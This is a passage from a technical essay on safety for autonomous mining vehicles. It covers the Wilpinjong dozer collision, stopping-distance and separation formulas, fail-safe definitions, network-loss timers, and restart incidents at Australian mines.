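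Grading the restrictions by zone concentrates the lost production where the danger is. Suppose a warehouse truck normally travels at 1.5 m/s but has to slow to 0.3 m/s through a narrow passage 10 m long. The passage takes 33 seconds instead of 7, but the rest of the route is unaffected. Fences take up floor space, and closed gates force people to take detours. The scheme also depends on people noticing when they enter a zone with different rules. In the ordinary operating zone, it cannot depend on much more than that, because an untrained visitor may be standing in the aisle.

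Mines already use a simple form of grading. The Western Australian code calls for access controls in autonomous, manned and mixed-fleet areas. But a pit changes shape every day, while a warehouse aisle can stay in place for years. Each additional zone therefore gives the mine another boundary to move, mark and explain to everyone on shift.

### The Wilpinjong collision

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into a manned excavator at Wilpinjong, a coal mine near Mudgee in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's unusually detailed report, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), shows how people and machines can collide without anyone crossing a boundary.

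The mine operator, Peabody Energy, used dozers to push away the rock and soil above the coal. The working area was about 300 m long and 135 m wide, and had 30 lanes called slots. A controller in a trailer assigned a dozer to a slot and made the first push by remote control to record the terrain. The dozer could then repeat the push up to 12 times without intervention.

The excavator cleared material from behind the slots, at the foot of a steep rock face called the highwall. It used this material to build a windrow between itself and the back of the slots. Normally it worked in one half of the area while the dozers worked in the other. A site rule prohibited manned machines from working in any slot that a dozer was using.

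Two geofences surrounded the area, one inside the other. The outer one, part of a Leica system, was meant to keep vehicles out. It sounded an alarm if a vehicle with a Leica unit crossed it, but could not stop the vehicle. The inner one, part of a Caterpillar system, kept the dozers in by stopping any that started to leave. The excavator had no Caterpillar unit, and its Leica unit was out of action because of a damaged boom sensor, so neither the dozers nor the controller's display received its position. Its driver relied on the radio and on what he could see.

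At the start of the shift, the driver saw a windrow behind slot 16. At about 10.30 am, a supervisor sent him to build an earth bank along the top of the highwall. He took a meal break at about 12.30 pm, then discussed the afternoon's work with a trainee controller and the trainee's instructor. He said he would bring down loose rock from the highwall and move to the southern area. Nobody discussed which slots the three dozers were using. The driver thought they had all moved south during his break, but one, DZ2003, was still in slot 16.

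The excavator driver resumed work at 1.30 pm and headed south between the highwall and the windrow, with piles of material blocking his view of the dozers. At slot 16 the windrow ended, and the excavator moved past it into the slot. The trainee was watching another dozer at the time, then switched to a third, which had stopped pushing, and started looking for the fault. At about 1.40 pm, DZ2003 finished a push and reversed into the excavator.

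The impact pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways, into the base of the highwall. DZ2003 had not reached its programmed coordinates, so it kept reversing and hit the excavator several more times. Eventually DZ2003's tracks lost grip. After they had slipped for five seconds, the control system registered a fault and stopped the machine, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

The driver had tried to radio the controller, but the channel was busy. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped. He was not injured, but he needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder. It could have been much worse, because this excavator was smaller than those the mine had previously used in the area, and its cab was about as high as the ripper box on the back of the dozer.

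Neither geofence had failed, because nothing had crossed either one. Even if the excavator's Leica unit had been working, the outer boundary would not have triggered an alarm.

A geofence checks one machine at a time, testing whether its position *p* is inside a zone *Z*. Preventing collisions requires checking that every pair of machines, at positions *p*₁ and *p*₂, stays more than a minimum distance *d* apart. With three dozers and an excavator, there were six pairs. The dozers had collision avoidance, but it did not have the excavator's position, so it could not protect the three pairs that included the excavator. Keeping those machines apart depended on the windrow, the site rule and what people told each other.

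The investigators found weaknesses in all three. The dozers moved around so much that the windrow was an unreliable barrier, and inspections had missed the gap. Some workers had not been trained in the latest procedures. Nobody had reset the cameras that were supposed to give an overview of the area, and the camera feed shared a screen with the Leica system. The mine had also gone from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four in 2018 without assessing whether the extra movements required more controls. Its risk assessment had identified collision avoidance for manned machines as a possible control, but the mine had decided this was not reasonably practicable.

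After the collision, the mine installed a system that gives an alert if a dozer comes within 25 m of the excavator's centre of rotation and stops the dozer at 20 m. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the slot that the dozer is using. A controller can override the stop for 30 seconds to move the dozer clear. Everyone who enters the area must carry a device that can stop all semi-autonomous dozers within 400 m, so a driver in the same situation would not have to wait for a free radio channel. Manned machines must also stay at least two slots away from an active one. If the 30 slots divide the 300 m evenly, two slots span about 20 m, the same as the stopping radius.

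With these controls in place, the mine no longer needed windrows inside the zone. Relying on the controls instead is debatable. The regulator wants mines to question any use of procedures where a hard barrier or strong engineering control is available, and a windrow is a hard barrier that needs no power or network. But this windrow had a gap when the excavator reached slot 16, and the new boundary moves with the excavator. The new boundary also depends on a working unit in the excavator, and a damaged sensor had already disabled one such unit on the day of the collision. The control room's pre-start checks now include both geofences, the proximity system and the stop system.

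## Stopping distance and the space between vehicles

After the Wilpinjong collision, the mine set its dozers to stop 20 m from the excavator. Whether that gap is wide enough depends on the machine's stopping distance. A haul truck at full speed needs far more than 20 m to stop, and the distance varies with the road.

### How far a truck travels before it stops

Stopping distance has two parts. During the response time *t*, the sensors register the hazard, the software decides to brake and the brakes build up force. The truck is still moving at its original speed *v*, so it covers *vt*. Then the brakes slow it at a rate *a*. If that rate is constant, the truck takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, and covers *v*²/(2*a*). Together:

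*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose a truck is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) on a dry, level road. It takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then slows at 2 m/s². It covers 16.7 m before the brakes take hold and 30.9 m afterwards, about 48 m in all.

Neither assumption matches real trucks. The brake-test rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) assume stronger braking, about 2.9 m/s², but allow the brakes of the heaviest vehicles 2.5 seconds to respond. Those figures give a stopping distance of 49 m at 40 km/h, almost the same as before, without counting any time for sensors or software. Each extra half second of delay adds 5.6 m.

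Wet clay can lose up to half its friction. If the braking rate falls to 1 m/s² as a result, the braking distance doubles and the total stopping distance rises to 78 m. To stop within 48 m again, the truck has to slow to about 30 km/h.

Rain does not always lengthen stopping distance. According to the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Haul Road Inspection Handbook* (1999), a stop is limited by the friction the brakes can produce or the grip between tyre and road, whichever is weaker. Braking at 2 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 0.2, so this truck would stop as quickly as before if rain cut a road's coefficient from 0.6 to 0.3. The wet road in this example allows only 1 m/s², which means a coefficient of about 0.1, just above the handbook's figure for ice. A useful limit would therefore be based on the remaining grip rather than on rainfall.

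On a downhill slope at angle θ, gravity accelerates the truck forward at *g* sin θ, which is 0.98 m/s² on a 10% grade. The brakes have to cancel that pull before they can slow the truck, so the formula needs the net deceleration, *a* − *g* sin θ.

| Road | Net braking | Distance to stop from 40 km/h | Highest speed that stops in 48 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 2.00 m/s² | 48 m | 40 km/h |
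| Dry, 10% descent | 1.02 m/s² | 77 m | 30 km/h |
| Wet, level | 1.00 m/s² | 78 m | 30 km/h |
| Wet, 5% descent | 0.51 m/s² | 138 m | 22 km/h |
| Wet, 10% descent | 0.02 m/s² | 2.6 km | 5 km/h |

The slope alone adds about 30 m to the stopping distance, as does the wet surface alone, but together they add two and a half kilometres. A road-design formula from the University of Idaho explains why. It gives braking distance as *V*²/(2*g*(*f* + *G*)), where *f* is the friction coefficient and *G* is the grade, which is negative downhill. The distance therefore grows rapidly as *f* + *G* approaches zero. With *f* at 0.10 and *G* at −0.10, the denominator is zero and braking cannot slow the vehicle.

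The 5 km/h in the last row is not a safe speed, because if the grip were 3% worse than assumed, the truck would not stop, whatever its speed. Separate limits on speed, wetness and grade could all allow this ramp, so the site needs a limit that considers the three together.

The table also assumes that something, such as electric braking, holds the truck at 40 km/h during the response time. If the truck rolls freely, it gains about 5 km/h in those 1.5 seconds, and its stopping distance on the dry 10% descent increases from 77 m to 95 m.

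Load also affects stopping distance. *Proposed New Formulae for Brake Testing and In-service Performance*, an undated proposal from NSW DPI, then the New South Wales mine safety authority, starts from a minimum net deceleration on the steepest grade a truck will meet, which is 0.60 m/s² for service brakes in use. It uses that minimum to calculate the deceleration a truck must reach in a brake test on gentler ground. In one example, a truck rated at 60 tonnes fully loaded will work on a 13% grade but is tested on level ground at 50 tonnes. It must reach 2.24 m/s² in the test or, if the site measures distance instead, stop within 25.4 m from 32 km/h.

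That second figure looks like a mistake. The calculation inverts the mass ratio, and a truck braking at 2.24 m/s² would stop in under 18 m. A truck that only just met the 25.4 m limit would slow at about 0.03 m/s² on the 13% grade at full weight. All the proposed formulae assume that the wheels don't skid, so a truck can pass the test on a dry track but be unable to stop on a wet ramp.

### How far ahead the truck must see

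A truck that knows its position only to within half a metre needs that much more room, and so does an uncertain obstacle. Adding a margin *m* for position error, plus whatever gap the site wants left at the end, gives the working formula:

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2(*a* − *g* sin θ)) + *m*

MSHA's basic rule is that drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see, and its *Roadways and Dumping Locations Inspection Handbook* (2020) repeats this. An older MSHA handbook gives the example of a 60-ton truck on a 4% grade, where the posted limit is 25 mph and the driver can see 180 feet. The truck needs 226 feet to stop at that speed, so the road doesn't meet the rule.

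About 92 of those feet come from the 2.5 seconds that MSHA allows a driver to notice the hazard and react. A machine that noticed and reacted in half a second would stop in roughly 153 feet, and the road would pass. Automation has this advantage only if the sensors can reliably detect the hazard at 153 feet, in dust and at night.

Software can also solve the formula for speed. If *R* is the range at which the sensors reliably detect an obstacle and *a* is now the net braking, the highest safe speed is

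*v* = √((*at*)² + 2*a*(*R* − *m*)) − *at*

Suppose dust cuts the range to 30 m and the margin is 3 m. The example truck may then travel at up to 28 km/h on the dry, level road and 22 km/h on the wet one. On the wet road, a truck that slowed for dust but still used its dry braking figure would be going too fast.

MSHA prefers fixing the road over lowering the speed limit, as does Western Australia under its road code. MSHA's reason is that an inattentive driver may miss the lower limit. That reason is weaker for a driverless truck, which follows whatever limit is in its map.

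### Keeping vehicles apart

At manned mines, drivers keep their own distance. Some mines set a fixed gap, such as 200 feet on level ground and 400 feet on grades, while others set a time, such as four seconds. At 40 km/h, a truck travels 44 m in four seconds, slightly less than the example truck needs to stop on a dry, level road. The shortfall grows with speed, because doubling the speed doubles the gap but quadruples the braking distance. MSHA describes a more cautious approach that bases the gap on the following vehicle's full stopping distance.

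A driverless haulage system can enforce such a gap by dividing a route into sections and allowing only one truck in each at a time, as a 2018 article in *Hitachi Review* describes. Hitachi Construction Machinery's *Mining 101 (chapter 3)* traces the idea to railway signalling. When a truck reaches the start of a section, the fleet management system signals whether it may continue. The truck can drive through a section already reserved for it without contacting the central control system, so a brief network failure does not leave two trucks trying to use the same stretch of road.

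The reservation has to be long enough for the truck to stop in. A truck on the wet, level road needs its next permission at least 78 m before the end of its current section. If the software used the dry-road stopping distance and the permission did not come, the truck would run 30 m into road that may be reserved for another truck.

A reservation system controls only the machines that need its permission to enter a section. Hitachi does not assign sections to manned vehicles, because their routes are hard to specify in advance. It warns their drivers not to enter a section that a driverless truck holds, but a driver who misses the warning can still enter. Pedestrians and falling rocks can also enter, and the system has no record of them. The system also assumes that a truck stays in its lane, but the truck that slid at Jimblebar left its lane.

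If a vehicle's route is unpredictable, the system can project a protected area around it on the map and keep driverless trucks out of that area. Burns (2002) patented an early version for surface mines in *Dynamic safety envelope for autonomous-vehicle collision avoidance system*. His "safety envelope" is a moving shape around one vehicle, a much narrower concept than an operating envelope.

The protected area has to grow with speed and uncertainty. Take a manned water cart travelling at 40 km/h that needs 48 m to stop. If its last position report is two seconds old, it may already have moved 22 m. With a position error of 2 m, the protected area has to reach 72 m ahead of the last reported position. It should also widen towards the front, because the driver may turn. Once the system has confirmed that the cart is parked, the area can shrink to little more than the cart itself.

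If the cart's reports stop arriving, the software must keep enlarging the protected area or stop the trucks nearby, since the cart could be anywhere it has had time to reach. A vehicle without a working unit has no protected area, as happened with the excavator at Wilpinjong, and neither does a driver who has left the vehicle on foot. Removing an area too early can also set trucks moving towards whatever was inside it.

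Onboard obstacle detection can cover some of these gaps, because the obstacle does not have to carry anything or appear on a map. *Issues in obstacle detection for autonomous mining and construction vehicles* describes two approaches. One is to detect obstacles directly, for instance by sending out a beam and waiting for a reflection. The other is to detect ground the truck can drive on and treat everything else as an obstacle. The second should be better at finding a washed-out road or a missing edge, where there is nothing to reflect the beam, but it may stop the truck for a puddle or a patch of dust.

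Neither approach can detect something hidden behind a crest or another truck. Detection can also come too late, as it did in the water-cart collision.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code calls for layers of protection and redundancy, such as perception and collision avoidance systems. Reservation, protected areas and onboard detection fail to find hazards in different ways, but all three rely on the same truck braking on the same road. If they all use a dry-road stopping distance on a slick ramp, they will all leave too little room to stop, and the redundancy won't help.

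### The separation distance for industrial robots

Factories have a more explicit version of this calculation, because robots often work close to people. ISO 13855 deals with the simplest case, a sensor such as a light curtain in front of a dangerous machine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out its formula:

*S* = *KT* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. *T* is the total time the machine takes to stop. *C* allows for how far a hand or finger can pass through the curtain before the curtain detects it, and equals 8(*d* − 14) mm, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. If a person walks towards a machine that stops in half a second, and the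 curtain can detect 30 mm objects, the minimum distance is 800 mm plus 128 mm, or 0.93 m.

The formula assumes that the hazard is stationary. The same paper notes that when the hazard is a walking robot, the closing speed is the sum of the person's speed and the robot's. The robot's stopping time also varies with its gait and balance, so the paper offers *S* as a worst-case bound rather than a certified distance. A haul truck's stopping time similarly varies with the road surface.

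ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, handles movement on both sides. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give its protective separation distance as

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

| Term | What it covers | Nearest equivalent for a haul truck |
|---|---|---|
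| *S*ₕ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops; 1.6 m/s × total time if a constant is used | Distance the other vehicle or person covers; zero for a parked obstacle |
| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers while reacting | *vt* |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | *v*²/(2*a*), corrected for grade |
| *C* | Distance a body part can enter the sensing field before detection | Distance an object can come into view before the sensors confirm it |
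| *Z*_d | Error in the person's measured position | Error in the other vehicle's reported position |
| *Z*ᵣ | Error in the robot's own position | Error in the truck's own position |

The main difference is *S*ₕ, which the truck formula leaves out because it treats the hazard as stationary. On the dry, level road, the example truck takes about 7 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 11 m in that time, so someone well clear of the road when the truck begins to react could be in front of it before it stops. An oncoming manned vehicle travelling at 40 km/h without braking would cover 78 m in the same time, so the two vehicles need 126 m between them rather than 48 m.

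Because of this term, weaker braking also increases the required separation by more than the robot's own extra stopping distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recalculates a robot's separation distance with braking reduced to 1.2 m/s², 60 milliseconds more reaction time and 0.10 m more sensing uncertainty. The distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. The figures imply that the robot was moving at 1 m/s and could originally brake at 2 m/s². In that case, the robot travels only 0.17 m further, and the other 0.53 m is the extra distance the person walks before it stops. The measured separation in the paper's example is 2.0 m, so the person is 0.86 m too close.

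A robot's stop follows the same physics as a truck's. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models it as constant speed during the reaction time, then uniform braking. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the separation rule for the robot's highest safe speed, just as a truck's can be calculated from its sensor range. The specification has no term for grade, however, because it assumes a factory floor.

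*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications, now incorporates part of ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) still describes the two documents as complementary. The paper also reports that ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, now excludes underground use, extreme climates and applications on mobile platforms. A mine can borrow the list of terms but can't cite the robot standards as proof that its own distances are safe.

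### What wide margins cost

On an open haul road, requiring a wide gap between trucks has almost no effect on production. If 20 trucks each make two trips an hour, a loaded truck passes any given point every 90 seconds. At 40 km/h, that puts the trucks about a kilometre apart, far more than the software requires, whether its minimum is 48 m or 78 m. Mines lose production where paths meet, at intersections, excavators and dumps, and when a truck stops for an obstacle that isn't there.

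A truck loses about 20 seconds to a false stop from 40 km/h if it sets off again by itself and accelerates at 0.3 m/s². If a controller first has to check the road and clear the truck, that might add two minutes. With five of these longer stops per truck in a 12-hour shift, a fleet of 20 would lose nearly four of its 240 truck-hours, not counting delays to the trucks behind. Some false stops also end in a slide, as in British Columbia.

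Those numbers are assumed, and no measured figure for haul trucks seems to be public, though there are some for robot cells. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stop zone that grows with the robot's speed. Production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety interventions, a smaller increase than under a conventional scheme that adjusted speed by distance. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a sorting task in which zones that varied with the speed of the robot and the person cut completion time by 10%. But a robot arm can stop and restart in a moment, so neither percentage is much of a guide to a loaded truck on a ramp.

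To reduce separation further, Himmelsbach and colleagues propose letting a robot come closer to machines than to people if its sensors can tell them apart. They object that a robot slows for a delivery vehicle exactly as it would for a person, although hitting the vehicle would cost only money. They tested thermal cameras, which detected a person at up to 4 m. A mine would need more than ten times that range, and the distinction is less useful there because a water cart is a machine with a person inside. Anyone misclassified as a machine would also get the smaller margin.

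Another approach adjusts the zones according to where people have been. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) tracks the people in a cell, builds a heat map of their positions, proposes a new safety configuration and compares it with the old one on cost, cycle time and space. This could help a site find badly placed zones. But if a mine used such a map to reduce its margins wherever it had seldom recorded anyone, trucks would have the least room to stop for a surveyor who went somewhere unusual.

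Frequent false stops at a site will create strong pressure to reduce the safety margin. The quickest fixes are to make the sensors less sensitive, shorten the distance at which they trigger the brakes, or assume better braking than the road provides. None of these would look like a mistake in dry weather, when 48 m is enough room to stop, but a truck can need 78 m in the rain.

Shortening the stopping distance itself is safer, whether through faster brake response, a rougher road surface or a lower speed where false stops cluster. A slower truck doesn't need to react as early, so it can ignore dust and phantom objects further down the road. Dropping from 40 to 30 km/h over 500 m adds 15 seconds. Over 24 trips in a shift, that comes to six minutes per truck, about half the time lost to five false stops that a controller has to clear.

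## Safe states, failure responses and restarting

A truck that stops within its 48 m limit has avoided one collision, but it can still slide, block an escape route, or drive off again while someone is climbing its ladder. The operating envelope therefore has to specify what state a machine should reach after a failure, how it gets there, and what must happen before it moves again.

### What counts as a safe state

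The Department of Mines and Petroleum defines a safe state as a condition, "whether the equipment is operating or shut down", in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. By this definition, a truck driving along a dry road with working sensors is in a safe state, and one parked just beyond a blind crest may not be. Elsewhere in its code, the department describes fail-to-safe design as a shutdown. An engineer who read only that passage might conclude that switching the machine off is always enough.

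ISO (2017) also allows a safe state to be a running one, but requires the level of risk to be acceptable based on a risk assessment. A state could therefore meet one definition and not the other. For example, a truck parked on a slope above a workshop may be very unlikely to roll away, which could satisfy the Western Australian wording. A risk assessment would also consider the people in the workshop, so the truck might not meet the ISO definition.

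Both definitions describe the machine, not the computer that controls it. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) credits this distinction to Kopetz's work on real-time systems. The distinction matters because a computer can shut down cleanly and leave a loaded truck rolling down a ramp. Stopping takes power for the electronics, brakes and steering, so ISO requires enough battery reserve to complete an orderly shutdown with the engine off. If a truck loses electrical power while working, it must maintain a safe state, and it should halt if the risk assessment calls for it.

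### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Stolte and colleagues found that engineers are inconsistent in how they use terms for a system's behavior after a fault. Some call a car "fail-operational" even if it can only drive to the roadside, while others reserve the term for a car that keeps driving normally. Stolte and colleagues propose a taxonomy based on whether the system is still safe, whether it still does its job, and how well.

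Let *f* be a combination of faults. Then *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performing its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped performing its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. Let *p*ₐ(*f*) be the performance still available, and *p*ₙ the performance expected of a system with no faults. The truck examples below are illustrative.

| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
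|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙ | One of two satellite receivers fails, and the other gives full accuracy |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙ | A sensor loses range, and the truck slows to match |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | The truck loses its network link, stops on level ground and stays there |
| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | The truck loses its network link, brakes on an icy ramp and slides |

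The fault and the response are the same in the last two rows, and only the road differs. A builder who calls a truck "fail-safe" therefore tells the mine very little unless they also name the faults and the conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise treats nuclear equipment as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation.

Faults can also occur together. Ten distinct faults can occur in 1,023 combinations, counting each fault on its own, and testing them one at a time covers only ten. Stolte and colleagues argue that a single combination the system cannot handle invalidates a label applied to the whole system.

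The label also depends on which part of the machine it describes. In one of the paper's examples, two electric motors share the work of steering a car. When one develops a fault, it stops exerting any force, which makes that motor fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only enough to steer safely at reduced performance, the steering is fail-degraded.

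Road-vehicle standards add the "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. One draft ISO standard equated this with a safe state. Stolte and colleagues disagree, because the condition a vehicle's safety mechanisms produce may still be unacceptably risky. For example, a car may have no better option than to stop in the fast lane of a motorway. A mine's control system can reduce this risk by holding back the driverless trucks behind a stopped one, but it still depends on the drivers of manned vehicles to respond.

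### When the network link drops

A truck cannot receive a stop command over a dead link, so the loss of signal has to trigger the stop. The control system sends a short message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the truck's computer resets a timer each time a valid one arrives. If the timer runs out, the truck stops by itself.

A message that arrives may still be too old or too corrupted to use. Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023), in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles*, list four errors that a receiver must detect to ensure its messages are timely: unacceptable delay, unintended repetition, incorrect sequence and loss. Without such checks, a message sent ten seconds ago could reset the timer as if it were new. The receiver can detect old messages by their sequence numbers and time stamps, and corrupted ones by recalculating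 a checksum from the contents.

The length of the timer is a compromise. Builders don't seem to publish their settings, so suppose the system sends five messages a second and the timer runs for one second. At 40 km/h, the truck can travel 11 m after the last valid message before it begins to react. On a dry, level road, the example truck needs about 59 m to stop instead of 48 m.

A timer of 0.4 seconds would save nearly 7 m, but it would run out after only two missing messages in a row. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of going missing, independently of the others. A truck that runs 20 hours a day should receive 360,000 messages, so with the 0.4-second timer it would stop about 36 times a day. With the one-second timer, which needs five losses in a row, it would stop roughly once in 75 years.

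Real networks do much worse than that because they tend to lose several messages in a row, such as when a truck passes behind a wall of rock. Under the Western Australian code, planners should consider how long a truck takes to switch from one wireless cell to the next. If the switch takes 0.8 seconds, a truck with a 0.4-second timer could stop at the same bend on every lap.

Once the timer runs out, the truck still has its map, its position and its sensors, so it can steer along its lane as it brakes. It also rarely needs to brake hard, because a lost link doesn't mean there is an obstacle ahead. Braking at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² would make a skid like those in British Columbia less likely, but the truck would need 78 m to stop, plus the 11 m it travels while the timer runs, and the control system would have to keep that whole distance clear.

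The truck cannot report that it has lost contact, so the control room needs its own timer. When it runs out, the controller should get an alarm with the truck's last known position and the time of its last message. The display also needs to show whether a truck has lost contact or is waiting for something else.

Someone then repairs the network or goes out to the truck. If the link returns first, the truck may still hold the command it was carrying out when it stopped, and a repair crew may have walked into its path since. Some of the engineers whom Stolte and colleagues review say a fail-safe system must stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as an external reset. A cautious design would discard the old command. The controller would find out why the truck stopped, confirm by radio where everyone nearby is, and issue a new command if the site's rules allow the controller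 to restart the truck. The truck would sound its horn, wait and then move off. The department suggests that a restricted mode may suit some non-critical events, so a truck might run slowly until its link had held for several minutes.

If an outage stops 20 trucks and one controller spends two minutes clearing each one to restart, the last truck waits 40 minutes and the fleet loses seven truck-hours. If outages are frequent, the mine's operators will be tempted to let the trucks restart automatically.

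### Lost position, failed sensors and emergency stops

A truck with no position is easier to deal with than one with a wrong position, because a missing value is obvious. ISO's list of positioning failures includes an inaccurate position, an inaccurate heading and a poor match between the truck's position and the terrain map. Detecting any of these requires a second source of information. BSI, the British standards body, states on its page for the current edition of the ISO standard, *BS ISO 17757:2019* (2019), that a machine that meets the standard can keep a safe state even if one of its positioning mechanisms fails or deteriorates.

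If the satellite signal disappears, the truck can use its inertial unit to estimate its movement accurately enough to stop, but not to finish the trip. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of *bt*²/2 after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.02 m/s², the estimated position would be off by half a metre after 7 seconds, about the time the truck takes to stop from 40 km/h on a dry, level road. After 30 seconds it would be off by 9 m, which could put the truck in the opposite lane.

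A sensor fault may not require a stop. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe earlier work by Colwell and colleagues in which a vehicle with a reduced detection range continues to operate, but in a smaller set of conditions. If the example truck's range dropped to 30 m, its speed limit on a dry, level road would be 28 km/h, the same as in dust. This works only if the software can determine how much range is left. If the sensor readings conflict, it can't, and the truck has to stop.

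None of these responses can begin until the system detects the fault. The dozer at Wilpinjong kept driving into the excavator until the system registered its slipping tracks as a fault.

A person has to trigger an emergency stop. A controller can do this through the all-stop system. Where a risk assessment shows the need, ISO also requires a remote-stop system, which lets someone on the ground halt every machine within a set range of a portable device, or in the whole zone. The 2019 edition of the standard still has clauses on both systems, according to the contents list from DIN, the German standards body. Both need some way to deal with a failed radio link, and the probability that a stop function fails when needed is a separate calculation. An all-stop halts every truck regardless of its position, including those on steep ramps.

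### Stationary or secured

After either kind of stop, a machine is in what ISO calls a halted state, in which all motion has stopped and an operator must act before it can resume. That operator may be in a control room hundreds of kilometres away, unable to see anyone climbing the truck's ladder. ISO therefore defines a separate approach mode, in which the machine will not move unless someone on board intervenes. The machine must also indicate that it is in this mode.

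| Condition | What can set the machine moving | May someone board? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The software, once the way is clear | No |
| Halted | An operator, possibly in the control room | Not on this basis alone |
| Approach mode | Someone on board | Yes, after the site's other checks |
| Isolated for maintenance | Someone removing the locks and restoring power | Yes, for the work the isolation covers |

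A truck can look the same from the ground in all four conditions, apart from its lights. The two operators in the near miss that WorkSafe WA reported in May 2021 mistook waiting trucks for disabled ones. The report does not name the mine or give the date of the event.

When the communications trailer failed and the trucks stopped, staff believed that both manned and driverless vehicles had lost communication, and that none of the driverless trucks could resume by themselves. Someone therefore gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

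Light vehicles near the two trucks had lost communication, and the control system had projected a "safety bubble" around each one, the same kind of protected area that keeps trucks away from a water cart. The trucks, which had never lost communication, were in "exception mode", waiting for the bubbles to clear.

As the operators moved to board, someone deactivated the last of the silent vehicles, which removed the only remaining bubble keeping the trucks stopped. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

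If the trucks had lost communication, deactivating the light vehicles would have been sensible and probably harmless. But the staff had misdiagnosed the fault, and doing so released the trucks. The control system tracked vehicles but had no record of the two people on foot, and the trucks' sensors did not detect anyone about to board.

WorkSafe WA found that the operators had not looked at the mode lights and that staff did not understand how the trucks behaved in each mode. Earlier network problems may also have made people less wary. The trucks were in exception mode when they should have been suspended, and people at the mine could override functions intended as critical safety controls. WorkSafe WA told mines to define the states in which someone may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

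Better lights and training would help, but they still rely on a person to check every time. A remote stop like the one ISO describes would have been a stronger protection. If the operators had used one before they approached, the trucks could not have moved until an operator acted, whatever happened to the bubbles.

### Restarting after an outage

A similar sequence ended in a collision at a Queensland coal mine in August 2023. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) does not name the mine, but Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* identifies it as BHP Mitsubishi Alliance's Goonyella mine (also known as Goonyella Riverside).

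Communication failed on a circuit where driverless trucks were hauling. An excavator driver lowered his bucket to the ground and left the cab. As he was on his way back, communication returned, and a truck that had already lined up for loading began to reverse towards the excavator. He could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm. He was not injured.

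The chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects, and that mine operators were responsible for working with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union said the incident showed "a failure in safety systems". Both can be right, because a truck can work as designed while the design or the site's procedure still allows it to restart before anyone has checked where the excavator driver is. It's unclear from either account whether a controller cleared the truck or it resumed by itself, so it's hard to say whether the design or the procedure was at fault.

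The magazine reported that the inspectorate wanted mines to review their start-up procedures after outages. The inspectorate asked whether an alarm sounds before start-up, whether someone must first make positive contact with the operators on the circuit, and what rules apply to leaving a machine during an outage. It also asked whether mines had considered excavators that can detect when the driver is not in the seat. This would give the control system the information it lacked at Goonyella, so a truck could wait until the driver had sat down again, but it would not protect a surveyor standing beside the excavator.

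The evidence from Christmas Creek, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, is thinner. In 2019, a driverless truck moving slowly hit a parked one there, and nobody was hurt. The trade site Mining.com reported in *Not so autonomous* that the collision was "believed" to have followed a loss of Wi-Fi coverage. Elizabeth Gaines, then chief executive of Fortescue, the mine's owner, said it was not caused by any failure of the company's autonomous haulage system.

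Whether those accounts conflict depends on what counts as the system. ISO's definition covers the machine and its supporting infrastructure, and ISO gives the communications network as an example of the latter. By that definition, a Wi-Fi failure would be a system failure even if every truck worked properly. Gaines may have meant something narrower.

An outage would not fully explain the collision either. A truck that loses its link should stop, and its own sensors should be able to detect a parked truck without a network. Fortescue announced a full investigation, but no findings seem to be public. The Christmas Creek collision is therefore weak evidence about what happens in an outage, and even weaker evidence about restarting.

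### When stopping is the danger

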